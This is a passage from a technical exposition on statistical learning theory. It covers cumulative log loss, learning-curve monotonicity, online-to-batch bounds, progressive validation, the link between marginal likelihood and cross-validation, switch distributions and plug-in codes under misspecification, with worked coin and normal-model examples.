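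expected held-out loss of f̄ ≤ [R(0) + … + R(n − 1)]/n = E[L(n)]/n.

The same proof works for squared error but not for classification error rate, because a majority vote can be wrong more often than its members are on average.

Most people would use the final forecaster, fₙ, which has been trained on all n observations. The cumulative loss bounds its expected held-out loss if the learning curve never rises, because R(n) is then no larger than any of R(0), …, R(n − 1), and so no larger than their average. Without that condition the bound can fail, as the coin example shows.

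### A learning curve that rises

Suppose the coin is fair and the forecaster uses Laplace's rule. The table gives the held-out loss after n tosses and the average of the n held-out losses before it.

| Tosses n | R(n), bits | Average of R(0) to R(n − 1), bits | Is R(n) within the average? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.085 | 1.000 | No |
| 2 | 1.104 | 1.042 | No |
| 3 | 1.103 | 1.063 | No |
| 5 | 1.087 | 1.077 | No |
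| 7 | 1.072 | 1.079 | Yes |
| 10 | 1.056 | 1.075 | Yes |

Laplace's rule starts with a forecast of 50%, which is correct for this coin, so the first tosses can only move it away. After two heads, it gives heads a 75% chance, and the expected loss on the next toss is 1.21 bits instead of 1. The forecast moves back toward 50% only after many more tosses. The bound fails for every n up to 6, by 0.0004 bits at n = 6, and holds from n = 7 on.

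For n = 3, the mean of the forecasts f₀, f₁ and f₂ also satisfies the bound. Its expected held-out loss is 1.033 bits, compared with a bound of 1.063 bits and a loss of 1.103 bits for the forecaster trained on all three tosses.

### When more data cannot hurt

A Bayes mixture's held-out loss curve falls if the loss is also averaged over the prior. If the coin is drawn from the prior, the mixture's forecast is the correct conditional probability, so its expected loss on the next toss is the entropy of that toss given the earlier ones. The order of the tosses carries no information, so the toss after i + 1 others differs from the toss after i others only in that one more toss is known. Knowing one more toss cannot raise the entropy on average. With a uniform prior, the averaged losses are 1, 0.918, 0.874 and 0.846 bits after zero to three tosses, and they approach 0.721. The curve rises at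 first for some coins, including the fair one, but the more biased coins outweigh them in the average.

Until recently, it was an open question whether a plug-in forecaster's expected log loss always falls with more data, even when the model is true. One easy case is a forecaster that predicts a normal distribution with known variance, centred on the mean of i readings. Its expected squared error is the variance of the data plus that variance divided by i. *Minimizers of the Empirical Risk and Risk Monotonicity* (2019) uses this to prove that the expected log loss falls with every observation, even if the data are not normally distributed. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) still listed the general question as open for maximum likelihood with a true model.

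*On Learning-Curve Monotonicity for Maximum Likelihood Estimators* (Sellke and Yin, 2025) proves that the expected held-out loss of the maximum likelihood estimator falls with each further observation for two families of distributions. These are Gaussian distributions with unknown covariance, in any number of dimensions and with the mean known or unknown, and Gamma distributions with unknown scale. Each observation also reduces the loss by less than the one before. Variants of GPT-5.2 Pro found the proofs, and Sellke and Yin checked them.

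Their formulas also show that the bound is useless when the expected cumulative loss is infinite. With a known centre and an unknown width, the expected excess loss over the true distribution is infinite after one or two readings, because the estimated width can be far too small. It then falls, as the bound requires, to 0.82 nats after three readings, 0.36 after four and 0.07 after ten. The expected cumulative loss is therefore finite only if the analyst starts counting at the fourth reading. For binomial and Poisson data, the expected excess loss of the raw maximum-likelihood forecaster is infinite at every sample size, because some samples always lead it to assign probability zero to a possible outcome.

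When the model is misspecified, expected held-out loss is not guaranteed to fall as the sample grows. Sellke and Yin cite earlier constructions in which a forecaster that fits the wrong model family gets worse on average with more data.

### The logarithmic gap

Even when the bound holds for the final forecaster, it can be loose because the average includes early forecasts, made before the forecaster had learned much. The table uses the earlier approximation for a well-specified family, in which the excess loss after i observations is k/(2i) nats, with k = 10 parameters and i starting at 1.

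| Observations n | Average excess over the run (nats) | Average over the second half | Excess of the final forecaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.259 | 0.070 | 0.050 |
| 1,000 | 0.037 | 0.0069 | 0.0050 |
| 100,000 | 0.00060 | 0.000069 | 0.000050 |

When the excess loss falls as 1/i, its average over n observations is roughly ln n + 0.58 times its final value, or about 7.5 times at 1,000 observations and 12 times at 100,000. If it fell as 1/√i, as it does for some slower learners, the average would be about twice the final value.

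Subtracting the loss on the first half of the data partly corrects this problem. By the identity, the expected value of the difference, L(n) − L(n/2), is the sum of the held-out losses in the second half alone. In the table, the average over the second half is within 39% of the final value for large n. This average is noisier because only half the observations count as tests.

Proving a bound without the logarithm is harder. In *Bounds on Individual Risk for Log-loss Predictors*, Grünwald and Kotłowski (2011) observed that cumulative loss bounds are often easy to obtain for Bayesian forecasters, and posed the open problem of turning them into a bound at one fixed sample size. Van der Hoeven and colleagues regard suffix averaging as a general way to do this. They use the first half of the data only to build a prior, then average the forecasts made during the second half. For a distribution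 over d possible outcomes, their forecaster's excess loss is of order d/n, while converting the best cumulative bound would give d log n/n.

For Laplace's rule a short argument gives the bound at a fixed sample size directly. Take N observations with m possible outcomes. Hold out each observation in turn and forecast it from the other N − 1. If an outcome occurs c times in all, the rule sees it c − 1 times, adds one, and gives it probability c/(N + m − 1). The average loss on any data whatever is then

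entropy of the observed shares + log[1 + (m − 1)/N].

With i.i.d. data, each held-out loss has expected value R(N − 1), and the entropy of the observed shares is on average no more than that of the true distribution. The expected excess loss of Laplace's rule after N − 1 observations is therefore at most log[1 + (m − 1)/N], which has no factor of log N. After ten tosses of a coin, this bound is log₂(12/11) = 0.126 bits. The actual expected excess is 0.051 bits for the 80% coin and 0.056 bits for the fair one, and it equals the bound for a coin that always lands heads.

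The bound is close to (m − 1)/N nats. According to *Leave-One-Out Learning with Log-Loss* (2025), this is also the smallest worst-case regret that any method can guarantee when it must forecast each of N arbitrary observations from the others, and it is twice the value for i.i.d. data. Van der Hoeven and colleagues credit Braess and Sauer with an estimator that attains the i.i.d. value, an expected excess of (d − 1)/(2n) to leading order.

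In general, no forecaster can do much better than an excess of k/(2n). Barron and Hengartner (1998), in *Information theory and superefficiency*, derived this from Rissanen's lower bound on code length. If a forecaster's excess at step i stayed below c/i for some c smaller than k/2, then by the identity its total excess would grow no faster than c ln n. Rissanen's theorem allows that only on a set of parameter values with zero volume.

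### A held-out guarantee from the prior weight

As shown earlier, a Bayes mixture's cumulative loss exceeds that of a model with prior weight w by at most log(1/w). An online-to-batch conversion turns this into a bound on expected loss on new data.

Run the mixture on n observations and keep all n + 1 of its forecasters, f₀ to fₙ. Imagine one further observation, so that each forecaster has one test. The bound applies to all n + 1 tests, so the expected total is at most n + 1 times the model's held-out loss, plus log(1/w). Divide by n + 1 and use convexity, and the average of the n + 1 forecasters has

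expected held-out loss ≤ held-out loss of the model + log(1/w)/(n + 1).

With 1,000 equally weighted models and 1,000 observations, the last term is 0.010 bits. The inequality holds for every model on the list, including the best, even if none of them matches the distribution that generated the data.

Barron (1987), in *Are Bayes Rules Consistent in Information?*, studied the forecast of a Bayes mixture as an estimator of an unknown distribution. Compton, Lugosi and colleagues (2026), in *Ratio Covers of Convex Sets and Optimal Mixture Density Estimation*, trace the version that also averages over sample sizes, now called the progressive mixture rule, to the same paper. They credit Yang and Barron, and independently Catoni, with the guarantee that, for M equally weighted models, one of which is true, the rule's expected KL divergence from the truth is at most log M/(n + 1). No method improves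 on this order.

A method that picks one model from the list cannot give such a guarantee. Suppose a machine has one of two possible faults. Under both models 99.9% of its products are sound, but the rest are scratched under one model and cracked under the other. There is a 90% chance that the first 100 products are all sound, in which case the data fit both models equally well. If an analyst who must choose one model chooses the wrong one, her loss is infinite at the first defective product. The mixture gives each type of defect a probability of 0.05%, so its expected excess loss on the next product is 0.001 bits.

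The same conversion works for models with inputs. *Refined Risk Bounds for Unbounded Losses via Transductive Priors* (2024) applies it to logistic regression, which predicts a yes-or-no outcome from a weighted sum of inputs. The resulting bound holds for any input distribution, and its regret term does not grow with the size of the best weights. For regression with squared error, the paper's bounds match those of dedicated batch methods up to a logarithmic factor.

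### What a single run can guarantee

The bounds so far concern averages over many possible samples, but an analyst has only one sample. If every loss lies between 0 and 1, as with the error on a yes-or-no answer, a single run gives nearly as much certainty as a test set of the same size.

Let rᵢ be the held-out loss of the particular forecaster fᵢ that the run produced. The difference between rᵢ and the loss on observation i + 1 has expected value zero given the past, so the running total of these differences is a martingale. Hoeffding's lemma says that for a quantity with mean zero, confined to an interval of length 1, the expected value of e^(λD) is at most e^(λ²/8). This holds at each step whatever the past was, so the expected value for the sum of n differences is at most e^(nλ²/8). By Markov's inequality, the probability that the sum reaches nε is at most e^(nλ²/8 − λnε). The choice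 λ = 4ε makes this smallest and gives

P(average of the rᵢ ≥ L(n)/n + ε) ≤ e^(−2nε²).

For 1,000 observations, ε is 0.039 at 95% confidence, so a forecaster chosen at random from the run has an expected error at most 3.9 percentage points above the observed error rate. This is the same as the standard bound for one frozen forecaster tested on 1,000 separate items.

A run without mistakes allows a much stronger conclusion. Suppose a gambler starts with 1 unit and bets everything on each answer being correct, at fair odds given the errors rᵢ. Each correct answer multiplies his wealth by 1/(1 − rᵢ), and a mistake ruins him. If no mistake occurs in n rounds, his wealth is at least e to the power of the sum of the rᵢ. His wealth reaches 20 in a fair game with probability at most 1/20, so with 95% confidence the average error is below (ln 20)/n, or 0.3% for 1,000 observations. In 1989, Nick Littlestone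 published a detailed proof of the general result, in which the margin shrinks with the error rate. Van der Hoeven and colleagues describe his conversion as optimal for classification problems that some rule solves without error.

In *Beating the Hold-Out* (1999), Blum, Kalai and Langford turned the argument into a method for testing learning algorithms, called progressive validation. The analyst trains on one part of the data and sets aside n examples. The algorithm predicts the first of these, adds it to the training set, retrains, predicts the second, and so on. The error estimate is the fraction of the n predictions that are wrong, and the final predictor picks one of the n trained hypotheses at random for each new example. The proof requires only that each test example be independent of the hypothesis it tests, which may depend on earlier test examples.

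Blum and colleagues also proved that the estimate has no more variance than testing the output on n new examples, because of a small convexity effect. For example, if two hypotheses have error rates of 10% and 30%, testing each on one example gives variances of 0.09 and 0.21, which average 0.15. A random choice between them has an error rate of 20% and a variance of 0.16 per example.

In their experiment, the label was equal to one of 1,000 random yes-or-no features. The learner discarded every feature that did not match an example's label and took a majority vote of the rest. Each example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong features, so about one is left after ten examples and almost none after fifteen. When ten examples were held out for testing, small samples left too few training examples to eliminate nearly all the wrong features. Progressive validation let the learner train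 on the test examples too, and the learner's error was much lower.

Cesa-Bianchi, Conconi and Gentile (2004), in *On the generalization ability of on-line learning algorithms*, obtained their bounds by combining the theory of predicting arbitrary sequences, which makes no probability assumptions, with only elementary statistics. According to an earlier version of the paper, these results hold for any online algorithm and depend on the observed data. A user may prefer to pick one good hypothesis from the run rather than draw one at random. Cesa-Bianchi and Gentile (2005), in *Improved risk tail bounds for on-line algorithms*, proved what was then the strongest known bound for a hypothesis picked this way.

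### Log loss needs a floor under the forecasts

Log loss has no upper limit, so a short record can miss rare, very large losses. Suppose a coin lands tails once in 1,000 tosses on average, and a forecaster always gives tails a probability of 2^(−1000). The expected loss is one bit per toss, but there is a 90% chance that 100 tosses contain no tails, in which case the cumulative loss is practically zero. The record's average loss is still correct in expectation, because one record in ten contains a loss of at least 1,000 bits, but no inequality can recover the expected loss from a record without tails.

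The usual fix is to mix a small share μ of a fixed, spread-out forecast into every forecast. If outcomes are yes-or-no and the fixed forecast is 50%, every probability is then at least μ/2. With μ = 0.01, the loss is at most 7.6 bits, and the mixing adds at most 0.015 bits to any single loss. The martingale inequality then applies again, with a margin 7.6 times as wide.

That margin shrinks only as 1/√n, while the expected excess of a mixture shrinks as 1/n. The averaged mixture is not guaranteed to achieve the faster rate on nearly every run. Jean-Yves Audibert proved that for squared error its excess over the best model can be of order 1/√n with a probability too large to ignore. Van der Hoeven and colleagues explain that an average of models can be better than the best single model, so its excess over that model can be negative. Negative excesses on some samples can then cancel positive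 ones on others. For example, an excess of +0.1 on half of the samples and −0.1 on the other half has an expected value of zero.

Dylan Foster and colleagues made this mistake in a 2018 paper on logistic regression. They claimed a high-probability bound by the standard method of training several predictors and keeping the one that tests best. That method needs each predictor to have a reasonable chance of being good, which a small expected excess does not guarantee here. Others later found the proof incorrect.

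Van der Hoeven and colleagues obtained a valid bound by changing the loss that the mixture learns from. They score each model by the loss of the forecast halfway between the model's and the mixture's own. As the earlier example of 90% and 10% shows, the halfway forecast has a lower loss than the average of the two forecasts' losses, and the reduction grows with the disagreement between them. This disagreement also makes the excess fluctuate from run to run, but the reduction is large enough to cancel the fluctuation. For 1,000 models, yes-or-no outcomes, 100,000 observations and μ = 1/100,000, their theorem guarantees with 95% confidence that the averaged forecaster's expected loss is within 0.0031 nats of the best model's. The martingale inequality alone gives a margin of 0.047 nats on the forecaster's loss.

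Compton and colleagues found the best possible rates when the true distribution is one of the M candidate models and the models may give some outcomes probability zero. The expected bound and Markov's inequality together imply an excess loss of at most log M/(nδ) with probability at least 1 − δ. The optimal guarantee is of order log M · log(1/δ)/n, which the progressive mixture rule does not attain. With 1,000 models, 10,000 observations and δ = 0.001, the first bound is 0.69 nats and the second is 0.0048 nats up to a constant factor.

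They also treated the harder problem in which the truth is an unknown blend of M known distributions. They reduced the expected excess from the progressive mixture rule's order of M log(n/M)/n to the order of M/n. Their method first finds a rough estimate of the truth, then covers the neighbourhood of that estimate with a finite set of candidates. For every distribution nearby, some candidate gives each outcome at least 1/32 of the probability that distribution gives it. The number of candidates grows exponentially with M but does not depend on n, so the extra loss from learning which one to use is proportional to M. Like suffix averaging, this avoids counting the loss from the early stages of learning again. When the truth is not such a blend, the best rate remains unknown, and their bounds contain extra logarithmic factors.

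### Where the argument breaks

Every step so far assumes that the next observation is independent of the forecaster and has the same distribution as future data. Real data and common research practices violate this assumption in several ways.

**Drift.** If a coin lands heads 80% of the time for 1,000 tosses, Laplace's rule loses about 0.73 bits per toss. If the chance of heads then changes to 20%, the expected loss on the next toss is 1.92 bits. The expected cumulative loss over the first 1,000 tosses depends only on the old distribution. A rising loss will reveal the change, but only after it has happened.

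With dependent data, forecasting the next item in a sequence is a different task from forecasting a new sequence, and cumulative loss measures only the first. A forecaster who has learned the offset of the faulty scale described earlier keeps a low cumulative loss, but her expected loss on a reading from another scale of the same make is 1.32 bits higher than we would expect from her record.

Part of the theory still holds if the dependence fades with time and the process is stationary, meaning that its statistical behaviour does not change. Morawski, Després and Rehm (2025), in *How Patterns Dictate Learnability in Sequential Data*, proved that for a family with p parameters the excess loss after k observations is still about p/(2k) nats, and that the information the past carries about the future grows as (p/2) ln k. This result covers forecasts of the next value in the same sequence. It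 does not apply to the faulty scale, because the scale's offset never fades.

Reused data can make the average loss lower than the expected loss on new data. Suppose 500 questions have answers decided by fair coin tosses, and a data set contains each question twice in random order. A forecaster that memorizes answers loses one bit the first time each question appears and nothing the second time. Its average loss is 0.5 bits, but it will lose one bit on each new question. The same happens if a model was already trained on the test items. Training repeatedly on past observations between forecasts doesn't cause this problem, because the next observation is still new.

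The estimate L(n)/n is unbiased if n is fixed in advance, but it can be biased if the analyst stops when the score looks good. For example, a forecaster who guesses the tosses of a fair coin has an expected error rate of 50%. If an analyst stops after one toss when the guess is right and after two otherwise, she reports an error rate of 0, 1/2 or 1 with probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, so the expected value of the reported rate is 37.5%.

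A forecaster's cumulative loss is biased downward if the forecaster was chosen for its low loss on the same data. If 1,000 forecasters guess 100 tosses of a fair coin at random, the best of them will be right about 66 times. Its error rate of 34% is too low an estimate, because its expected error on new tosses is 50%. A valid bound must hold for all 1,000 forecasters at once. Applying the martingale inequality to each with a failure probability of 0.05/1,000 gives a margin of 22 percentage points, compared with 12 for a forecaster chosen in advance. An analyst who has tried many settings without counting them cannot make this correction and needs new data.

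## Choosing between models by cumulative loss

An analyst can run several candidate models through the same data and choose the one with the smallest cumulative loss. Whether that model will also forecast best from then on depends on the models' learning curves. As derived earlier, a model's expected cumulative loss is the sum of the heights of its learning curve at 0, 1, …, n − 1 observations, while its expected loss on the next observation is the height at n. If one model's curve is lower throughout, both its expected cumulative loss and its expected next loss are lower. If the curves cross, the model with the smaller total may already be the worse forecaster.

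Loss curves often cross, because a simple model has little to learn but a richer one can eventually get closer to the truth. Suppose readings follow a normal distribution with variance 1. A fixed model assumes that the mean is 0, while a flexible model is a Bayes mixture whose prior for the mean is normal with mean 0 and variance 1. If the true mean is 0.1, the fixed model's expected loss on every reading is 0.005 nats higher than that of the true distribution. The flexible model's excess is about 1/(2n) nats after n readings, so it forecasts better on average from about the 100th reading. Its expected total loss is still 1.3 nats higher than the fixed model's at that point, and stays higher until reading 529.

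### Dawid's case against cross-validation

In leave-one-out cross-validation, the analyst forecasts each observation from all the others. Unlike in a prequential run, observations then help to forecast each other, and Dawid objects that this makes the separate tests correlated.

When each forecast is the mean of the readings available for it, the one-step errors in a prequential run are uncorrelated, but the leave-one-out errors always add up to zero, so any two of them have a correlation of −1/(n − 1).

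That small correlation affects the choice between the fixed and flexible models. Let z be the average reading divided by its standard error, 1/√n. Added up over all readings, the flexible model's leave-one-out loss exceeds the fixed model's by about 1 − z²/2 nats. Its cumulative loss exceeds the fixed model's by

½ ln(n + 1) − (z²/2) · n/(n + 1) nats.

In both expressions, the first term is the penalty for the extra parameter and the second is the improvement in fit. If the true mean is 0, z² averages 1 at every sample size. Only the cumulative penalty grows with the data. The table gives the probability that each method selects the flexible model.

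| Readings | True mean 0: leave-one-out | True mean 0: cumulative loss | True mean 0.1: leave-one-out | True mean 0.1: cumulative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 16% | 3.1% | 35% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 16% | 0.9% | 96% | 70% |
| 10,000 | 16% | 0.2% | 100% | 100% |

When the mean is 0, leave-one-out adds a useless parameter in 16% of data sets, however large they are. It is therefore not consistent, meaning that its probability of choosing the true model does not approach 1 as the data grow. Fong and Holmes (2019), in *On the marginal likelihood and cross-validation*, cite a 1993 result by Jun Shao that cross-validation is consistent for linear models only if the share of data held out approaches 100%.

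Cumulative log loss also has the betting guarantee described earlier. If the fixed model is right, the flexible one has at most a 1-in-20 chance of ever leading by 4.32 bits. A leave-one-out score has no such guarantee, because its forecasts use later data that a bettor would not yet have had.

Van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, add the practical objection that leave-one-out may need forecasts that a forecaster cannot make. For example, a meteorologist's program that forecasts tomorrow's rain from past data may be unable to forecast today's rain from tomorrow's measurements.

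### The case for cross-validation

Leave-one-out does better in the last two columns of the table. With a true mean of 0.1 and 1,000 readings, the flexible model forecasts better, and leave-one-out selects it 96% of the time, compared with 70% for cumulative loss. Leave-one-out tests forecasters trained on n − 1 observations, which are almost the same as the one the analyst will use. Cumulative loss also includes the early forecasts, and Fong and Holmes point out that a tenth of its terms come from forecasts that use, on average, less than 5% of the available training data.

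Cross-validation that averages over all splits also doesn't depend on the order of the data. As shown earlier, a Bayes mixture of i.i.d. models has the same total log loss in any order, but a plug-in forecaster does not. Fong and Holmes proved that, for Bayesian updating, log loss is the only score with this invariance among those that apply a function g to a model's loss on each observation. Scoring two observations in turn must give the same result as scoring them together. With only one model in the mixture, this requires g(a) · g(b) = g(a + b), where a and b are the model's losses on the two observations, so g must be an exponential. With a second model, the exponential must also have the same rate as the one in the Bayesian update.

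Rissanen suggested coding unordered data in whichever order gives the shortest plug-in code. For the earlier readings 0, 0 and 3, his rule gives the smaller total of squared errors, 9 instead of 11.25. But the analyst has then used the outcomes to choose the order, so the forecasts are no longer tests on unseen data. Averaging over all orders gives 10.5 and avoids this bias, but it requires many more training runs.

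### Marginal likelihood as averaged cross-validation

Averaging over orders also connects the two methods exactly. The derivation by Fong and Holmes starts with a Bayes mixture of i.i.d. models and n observations:

1. Write out the n one-step losses for each of the n! possible orders. Every order has the same total, minus the log marginal likelihood.
2. Average the losses at each position over all the orders.
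3. At position i + 1, this average covers every training set of size i and every remaining observation as the test, all equally often. It is therefore the average cross-validation loss with p = n − i observations held out, CV(p).
4. Add up the positions:

L(n) = CV(1) + CV(2) + … + CV(n).

Take three coin tosses, two heads and one tail, forecast by Laplace's rule.

| Tosses held out | Tosses used for training | Average loss (bits) |
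|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 1.000 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.252 |
| 1 | 2 | 1.333 |
| Total | | 3.585 |

Laplace's rule gives this sequence probability 1/12, so its cumulative loss is log₂ 12 = 3.585 bits. For the ten tosses used earlier, leave-one-out gives 0.859 bits per toss, while the average over all ten training sizes is 0.895. That average covers 1,023 different test sets, but it can be computed with a single integral.

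Porta Mana (2019), in *A relation between log-likelihood and cross-validation log-scores*, obtained the same relation by averaging leave-one-out scores over all subsets of the data. *A Parsimonious Tour of Bayesian Model Uncertainty* (2019) describes cumulative log loss as cross-validation in which the analyst chooses the number of held-out observations uniformly at random. Cumulative log loss therefore gives equal weight to every training size from 0 to n − 1, whereas leave-one-out uses only n − 1.

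### How much of the total comes from the prior

The term CV(n) involves no training data, so it measures only how well the prior predicts the data. Fong and Holmes show the effect on 100 simulated points scattered around a straight line. They compare constant, linear and quadratic models, varying the prior variance of the slope and the quadratic coefficient. The table gives losses in nats, first for the whole run and then for forecasts made after a preparatory phase with 10 points, rescaled to 100 points.

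| Prior variance | Losses counted | Constant | Line | Quadratic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | All | 158.82 | 156.26 | 157.80 |
| 10,000 | All | 158.82 | 160.81 | 166.93 |
| 1 | After 10 points | 153.80 | 150.77 | 151.90 |
| 10,000 | After 10 points | 153.80 | 150.91 | 152.30 |

With the vague prior, the full total wrongly favours the constant. Raising the prior variance from 1 to 10,000 multiplies the prior's width by 100, which adds about ln 100 = 4.6 nats to the loss for each coefficient. The preparatory phase removes nearly all of this extra loss, but it should not be too long, because that can also shrink the differences between models. When Fong and Holmes trained on 90 points and tested on 10, the line's lead over the quadratic under the vague prior fell from 1.39 nats to 0.18.

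The same thing happened with real data on diabetes in 332 people. Under one prior, including a measure of family history improved the log marginal likelihood by 1.07 nats. When the prior variance was ten times larger, the model without the measure was better by 0.05 nats, although the estimated effect of family history was almost the same. After a preparatory phase, the model with the measure was better by about 1.4 nats under both priors.

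Dawid and Musio (2014) explain in *Bayesian Model Selection Based on Proper Scoring Rules* that when two models of different dimension both contain the truth, the prior adds a term that stays bounded, while the penalty on the larger model grows as ½ ln n nats per extra parameter. The prior therefore matters less as the data grow. With 100 observations, though, ½ ln n is only 2.3 nats, half the loss that the vague prior adds in the table.

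### Does marginal likelihood measure generalization?

Lotfi, Izmailov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization*, argue that prior sensitivity comes from a more basic mismatch. Marginal likelihood is the probability that the prior would have generated the training data, whereas someone choosing a trained model wants to know how well its posterior will predict new data.

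"Bayesian Model Selection, the Marginal Likelihood, and Generalization" (Lotfi et al., 2022) accepts marginal likelihood as a test of fixed hypotheses. In the early twentieth century, astronomers explained irregularities in Mercury's orbit by an unseen planet, orbital debris or a change to Newton's law. General relativity fitted the orbit and could have fitted few other orbits, so it had a much higher marginal likelihood than these explanations. Astronomers were not asking how well each theory would forecast after its parameters were fitted to the orbit.

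Cumulative loss can favour the model that forecasts worse after training. A prior spread over many sharply different solutions forecasts the first observations badly, but the posterior may soon concentrate on an excellent one. A prior concentrated on mediocre solutions gives better early forecasts, so its total loss can be lower even though its later forecasts are worse. Lotfi and colleagues report that for neural network architectures, marginal likelihood can be negatively correlated with performance on new data.

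Their remedy is the conditional marginal likelihood, which drops the first m − 1 terms:

−log p(xₘ, …, xₙ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁) = L(n) − L(m − 1).

The previous section used the same subtraction to reduce the logarithmic gap. Fong and Holmes's preparatory phase averages the subtraction over many choices of the first m − 1 observations.

Defenders of the full total could reply that, by the cross-validation identity, marginal likelihood does measure performance on unseen data, though at every training size and not only the final one. Lotfi and colleagues themselves expect the bias towards overly narrow priors to disappear with enough data. The conditional version also requires a choice of m, and it is noisier because it scores fewer observations.

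One of their arguments is weaker than the rest. They rewrite the log marginal likelihood as the average log likelihood of posterior samples minus the KL divergence from prior to posterior, and conclude that it reflects the performance of individual samples, not of the averaged forecast that Bayesians use. But by the chain rule, it also equals minus the sum of the log losses of averaged forecasts, so it does measure the performance of averaged forecasts, although at smaller sample sizes. Their main argument, about early terms, does not depend on this one.

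Dropping early terms does not protect against overfitting through the prior. Lotfi and colleagues used a small neural network to set the average curve of a prior over curves, and trained the network to maximize marginal likelihood. The resulting model fitted the training points but made confident, poor forecasts elsewhere. In coding terms, the receiver did not have this prior beforehand, so the sender would have to transmit it, and the score leaves out that part of the message. Lotfi and colleagues warn that tuning a model on the conditional marginal likelihood can overfit in the same way.

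For large models, analysts must also approximate the integral. The Laplace approximation replaces the posterior with a Gaussian around one peak. In one example from the paper, the data are centred on sin w and the prior for w is uniform between −α and α. Widening the range adds good and bad values of w in roughly equal proportion, so the true marginal likelihood hardly changes. But the Laplace estimate keeps falling as the range widens, because it counts only one peak. A poor choice of model can therefore come from the approximation rather than from marginal likelihood itself.

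### The catch-up phenomenon

Van Erven and colleagues found a large disagreement between total and current performance when they used two Bayes mixtures to forecast Oscar Wilde's *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time. The first-order model uses the previous character, and the second-order model uses the previous two. With an alphabet of 80 characters, the first would have 6,320 parameters and the second 505,600.

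For about the first 100,000 characters, the first-order model forecast better and built up a lead of roughly 40,000 bits. After that the second-order model forecast better, gaining about 0.19 bits per character, but its total loss did not catch up until about character 310,000. An analyst who compared totals at character 200,000 would have chosen the first-order model, even though the second-order model was by then the better forecaster.

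Averaging the two models with Bayesian weights does not help. The weights depend on the totals, so the average behaves like the first-order model until the totals meet. The prior-weight bound guarantees that the average does nearly as well as the better model over the whole book, but neither model is best throughout. A forecaster who switched models at character 100,000 would have saved about 40,000 bits by character 310,000 compared with using either model throughout.

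The remedy is the switch distribution, a Bayes mixture over sequences of models instead of single models. Each sequence specifies which model to use first, when to change and which model to change to. The prior-weight bound then applies to the best switching sequence. With one of the priors that van Erven and colleagues suggest, and an even chance of stopping or continuing after each model, a single switch at character 100,000 adds about 39 bits to the bound. If no switch is useful, the cumulative loss is at most one bit higher than with ordinary averaging. The running time is proportional to the number of observations times the number of models.

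By the betting argument, a Bayesian who believed the ordinary mixture would have given the switch distribution's lead a probability of at most 2^(−40,000). Some Bayesians told the authors that this only shows that the models or priors are bad, and that the solution is to find better ones. The authors agree that better models are worth using, but reply that correct priors may be impossible to find and that practitioners often have to use wrong models as well as they can.

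### AIC, BIC and switching

Of the two methods in the coin and bell-curve examples, leave-one-out usually behaves like the Akaike information criterion (AIC), and cumulative log loss like the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Both criteria start from the log loss of the best-fitting model in hindsight and add a penalty for its k parameters. The penalty is k nats for AIC and (k/2) ln n nats for BIC.

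The formula derived earlier for Laplace's rule shows the first link. With m possible outcomes, the rule's leave-one-out loss, summed over all observations, exceeds the loss of the best fit by about m − 1 nats, or one nat per free parameter.

BIC is usually consistent, unlike AIC. AIC often forecasts better when no model on the list is true but larger models come ever closer to the truth. Van Erven and colleagues study the estimation of a smooth density with a histogram. The best achievable cumulative excess loss grows in proportion to n^(1/3), and using about n^(1/3) bins achieves this rate. But that rule uses 100 bins for a million observations even when the density is flat and one bin would do. Bayesian averaging over the number of bins finds the single bin in the flat case, but an earlier theorem suggests that for other densities its excess loss is larger than the best achievable by a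 factor of order (ln n)^(2/3). Van Erven and colleagues attribute this extra loss to a catch-up phase each time more bins become worthwhile.

They proved that the switch distribution is consistent and also achieves the n^(1/3) rate. Yuhong Yang had shown that in some regression problems no method can be both consistent and optimal in the worst case. They suspect, but have not proved, that the two results are compatible because they judge the sum of the losses for one fixed truth, while Yang judges the loss at each sample size and lets the worst-case truth vary with sample size. Their method does not cover problems where the number of candidate models grows exponentially with the data, such as choosing a subset of many variables.

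### Plug-in codes when the model is wrong

Plug-in forecasters have another weakness, even when each model's learning curve falls smoothly. If the data come from a member of a one-parameter family, the plug-in code's expected excess over the best model is ½ ln n nats plus a constant. Grünwald and de Rooij, in *Asymptotic Log-loss of Prequential Maximum Likelihood Codes*, derived what happens when the data come from some other distribution P. For families such as the Poisson, the geometric and bell curves of known width,

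expected excess = ½ · (variance of P / variance of M*) · ln n + constant,

where M* is the member of the family closest to P in KL divergence. For bell curves with unknown width, the variances are those of the squared readings.

The formula follows from the error in the estimated mean. After i observations, the estimated mean has variance var(P)/i. An error of e in the mean adds about e²/(2 var(M*)) nats to the expected loss per observation. The expected excess loss is therefore about var(P)/(2i · var(M*)), and adding this up over i gives the formula. If every observation equals 4, for example, a Poisson plug-in forecaster has the right mean from the second observation on, so its excess loss stops growing.

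This distorts comparisons between families. A Poisson distribution with mean 4 has variance 4, while a geometric distribution with the same mean has variance 20. Instead of growing as 0.5 ln n, the geometric code's excess grows as 0.1 ln n if the counts are Poisson, and the Poisson code's excess grows as 2.5 ln n if the counts are geometric. Both distortions favour the geometric family. After 100 counts, the advantage is 2.7 bits for Poisson data and 13.3 bits for geometric data. The evidence for the true family grows in proportion to n, so the distortion matters most in small samples and for families that are hard to tell apart. In experiments with these two families, the error rate of plug-in codes fell more slowly than that of other universal codes.

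Bayes mixtures do not have this problem. Suppose a model of normal distributions assumes a variance of σ², but the readings have variance vσ². After i readings, a mixture with a flat prior uses a forecast variance of (1 + 1/i)σ². Its expected squared error is larger by the same factor, so the two effects cancel and the excess loss is the same as for a true model, whatever v is.

Grünwald and de Rooij conjecture that no forecaster restricted to members of the family can match this, so matching it would require forecasts from outside the family. Rissanen, Roos and Myllymäki construct such a forecast without a prior in *Model Selection by Sequentially Normalized Least Squares*. They give each possible value of the next reading the density it would have if it had been included in estimating the mean, then rescale so that the total probability is 1. For known σ², the result is a normal distribution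 centred on the plug-in forecast with variance (1 + 1/i)²σ². The table shows the expected excess in bits from the second reading to the thousandth.

| True variance / assumed variance | Plug-in | Bayes mixture, flat prior | Sequentially normalized |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | 1.3 | 5.0 | 8.8 |
| 1 | 5.4 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 21.6 | 5.0 | −8.7 |

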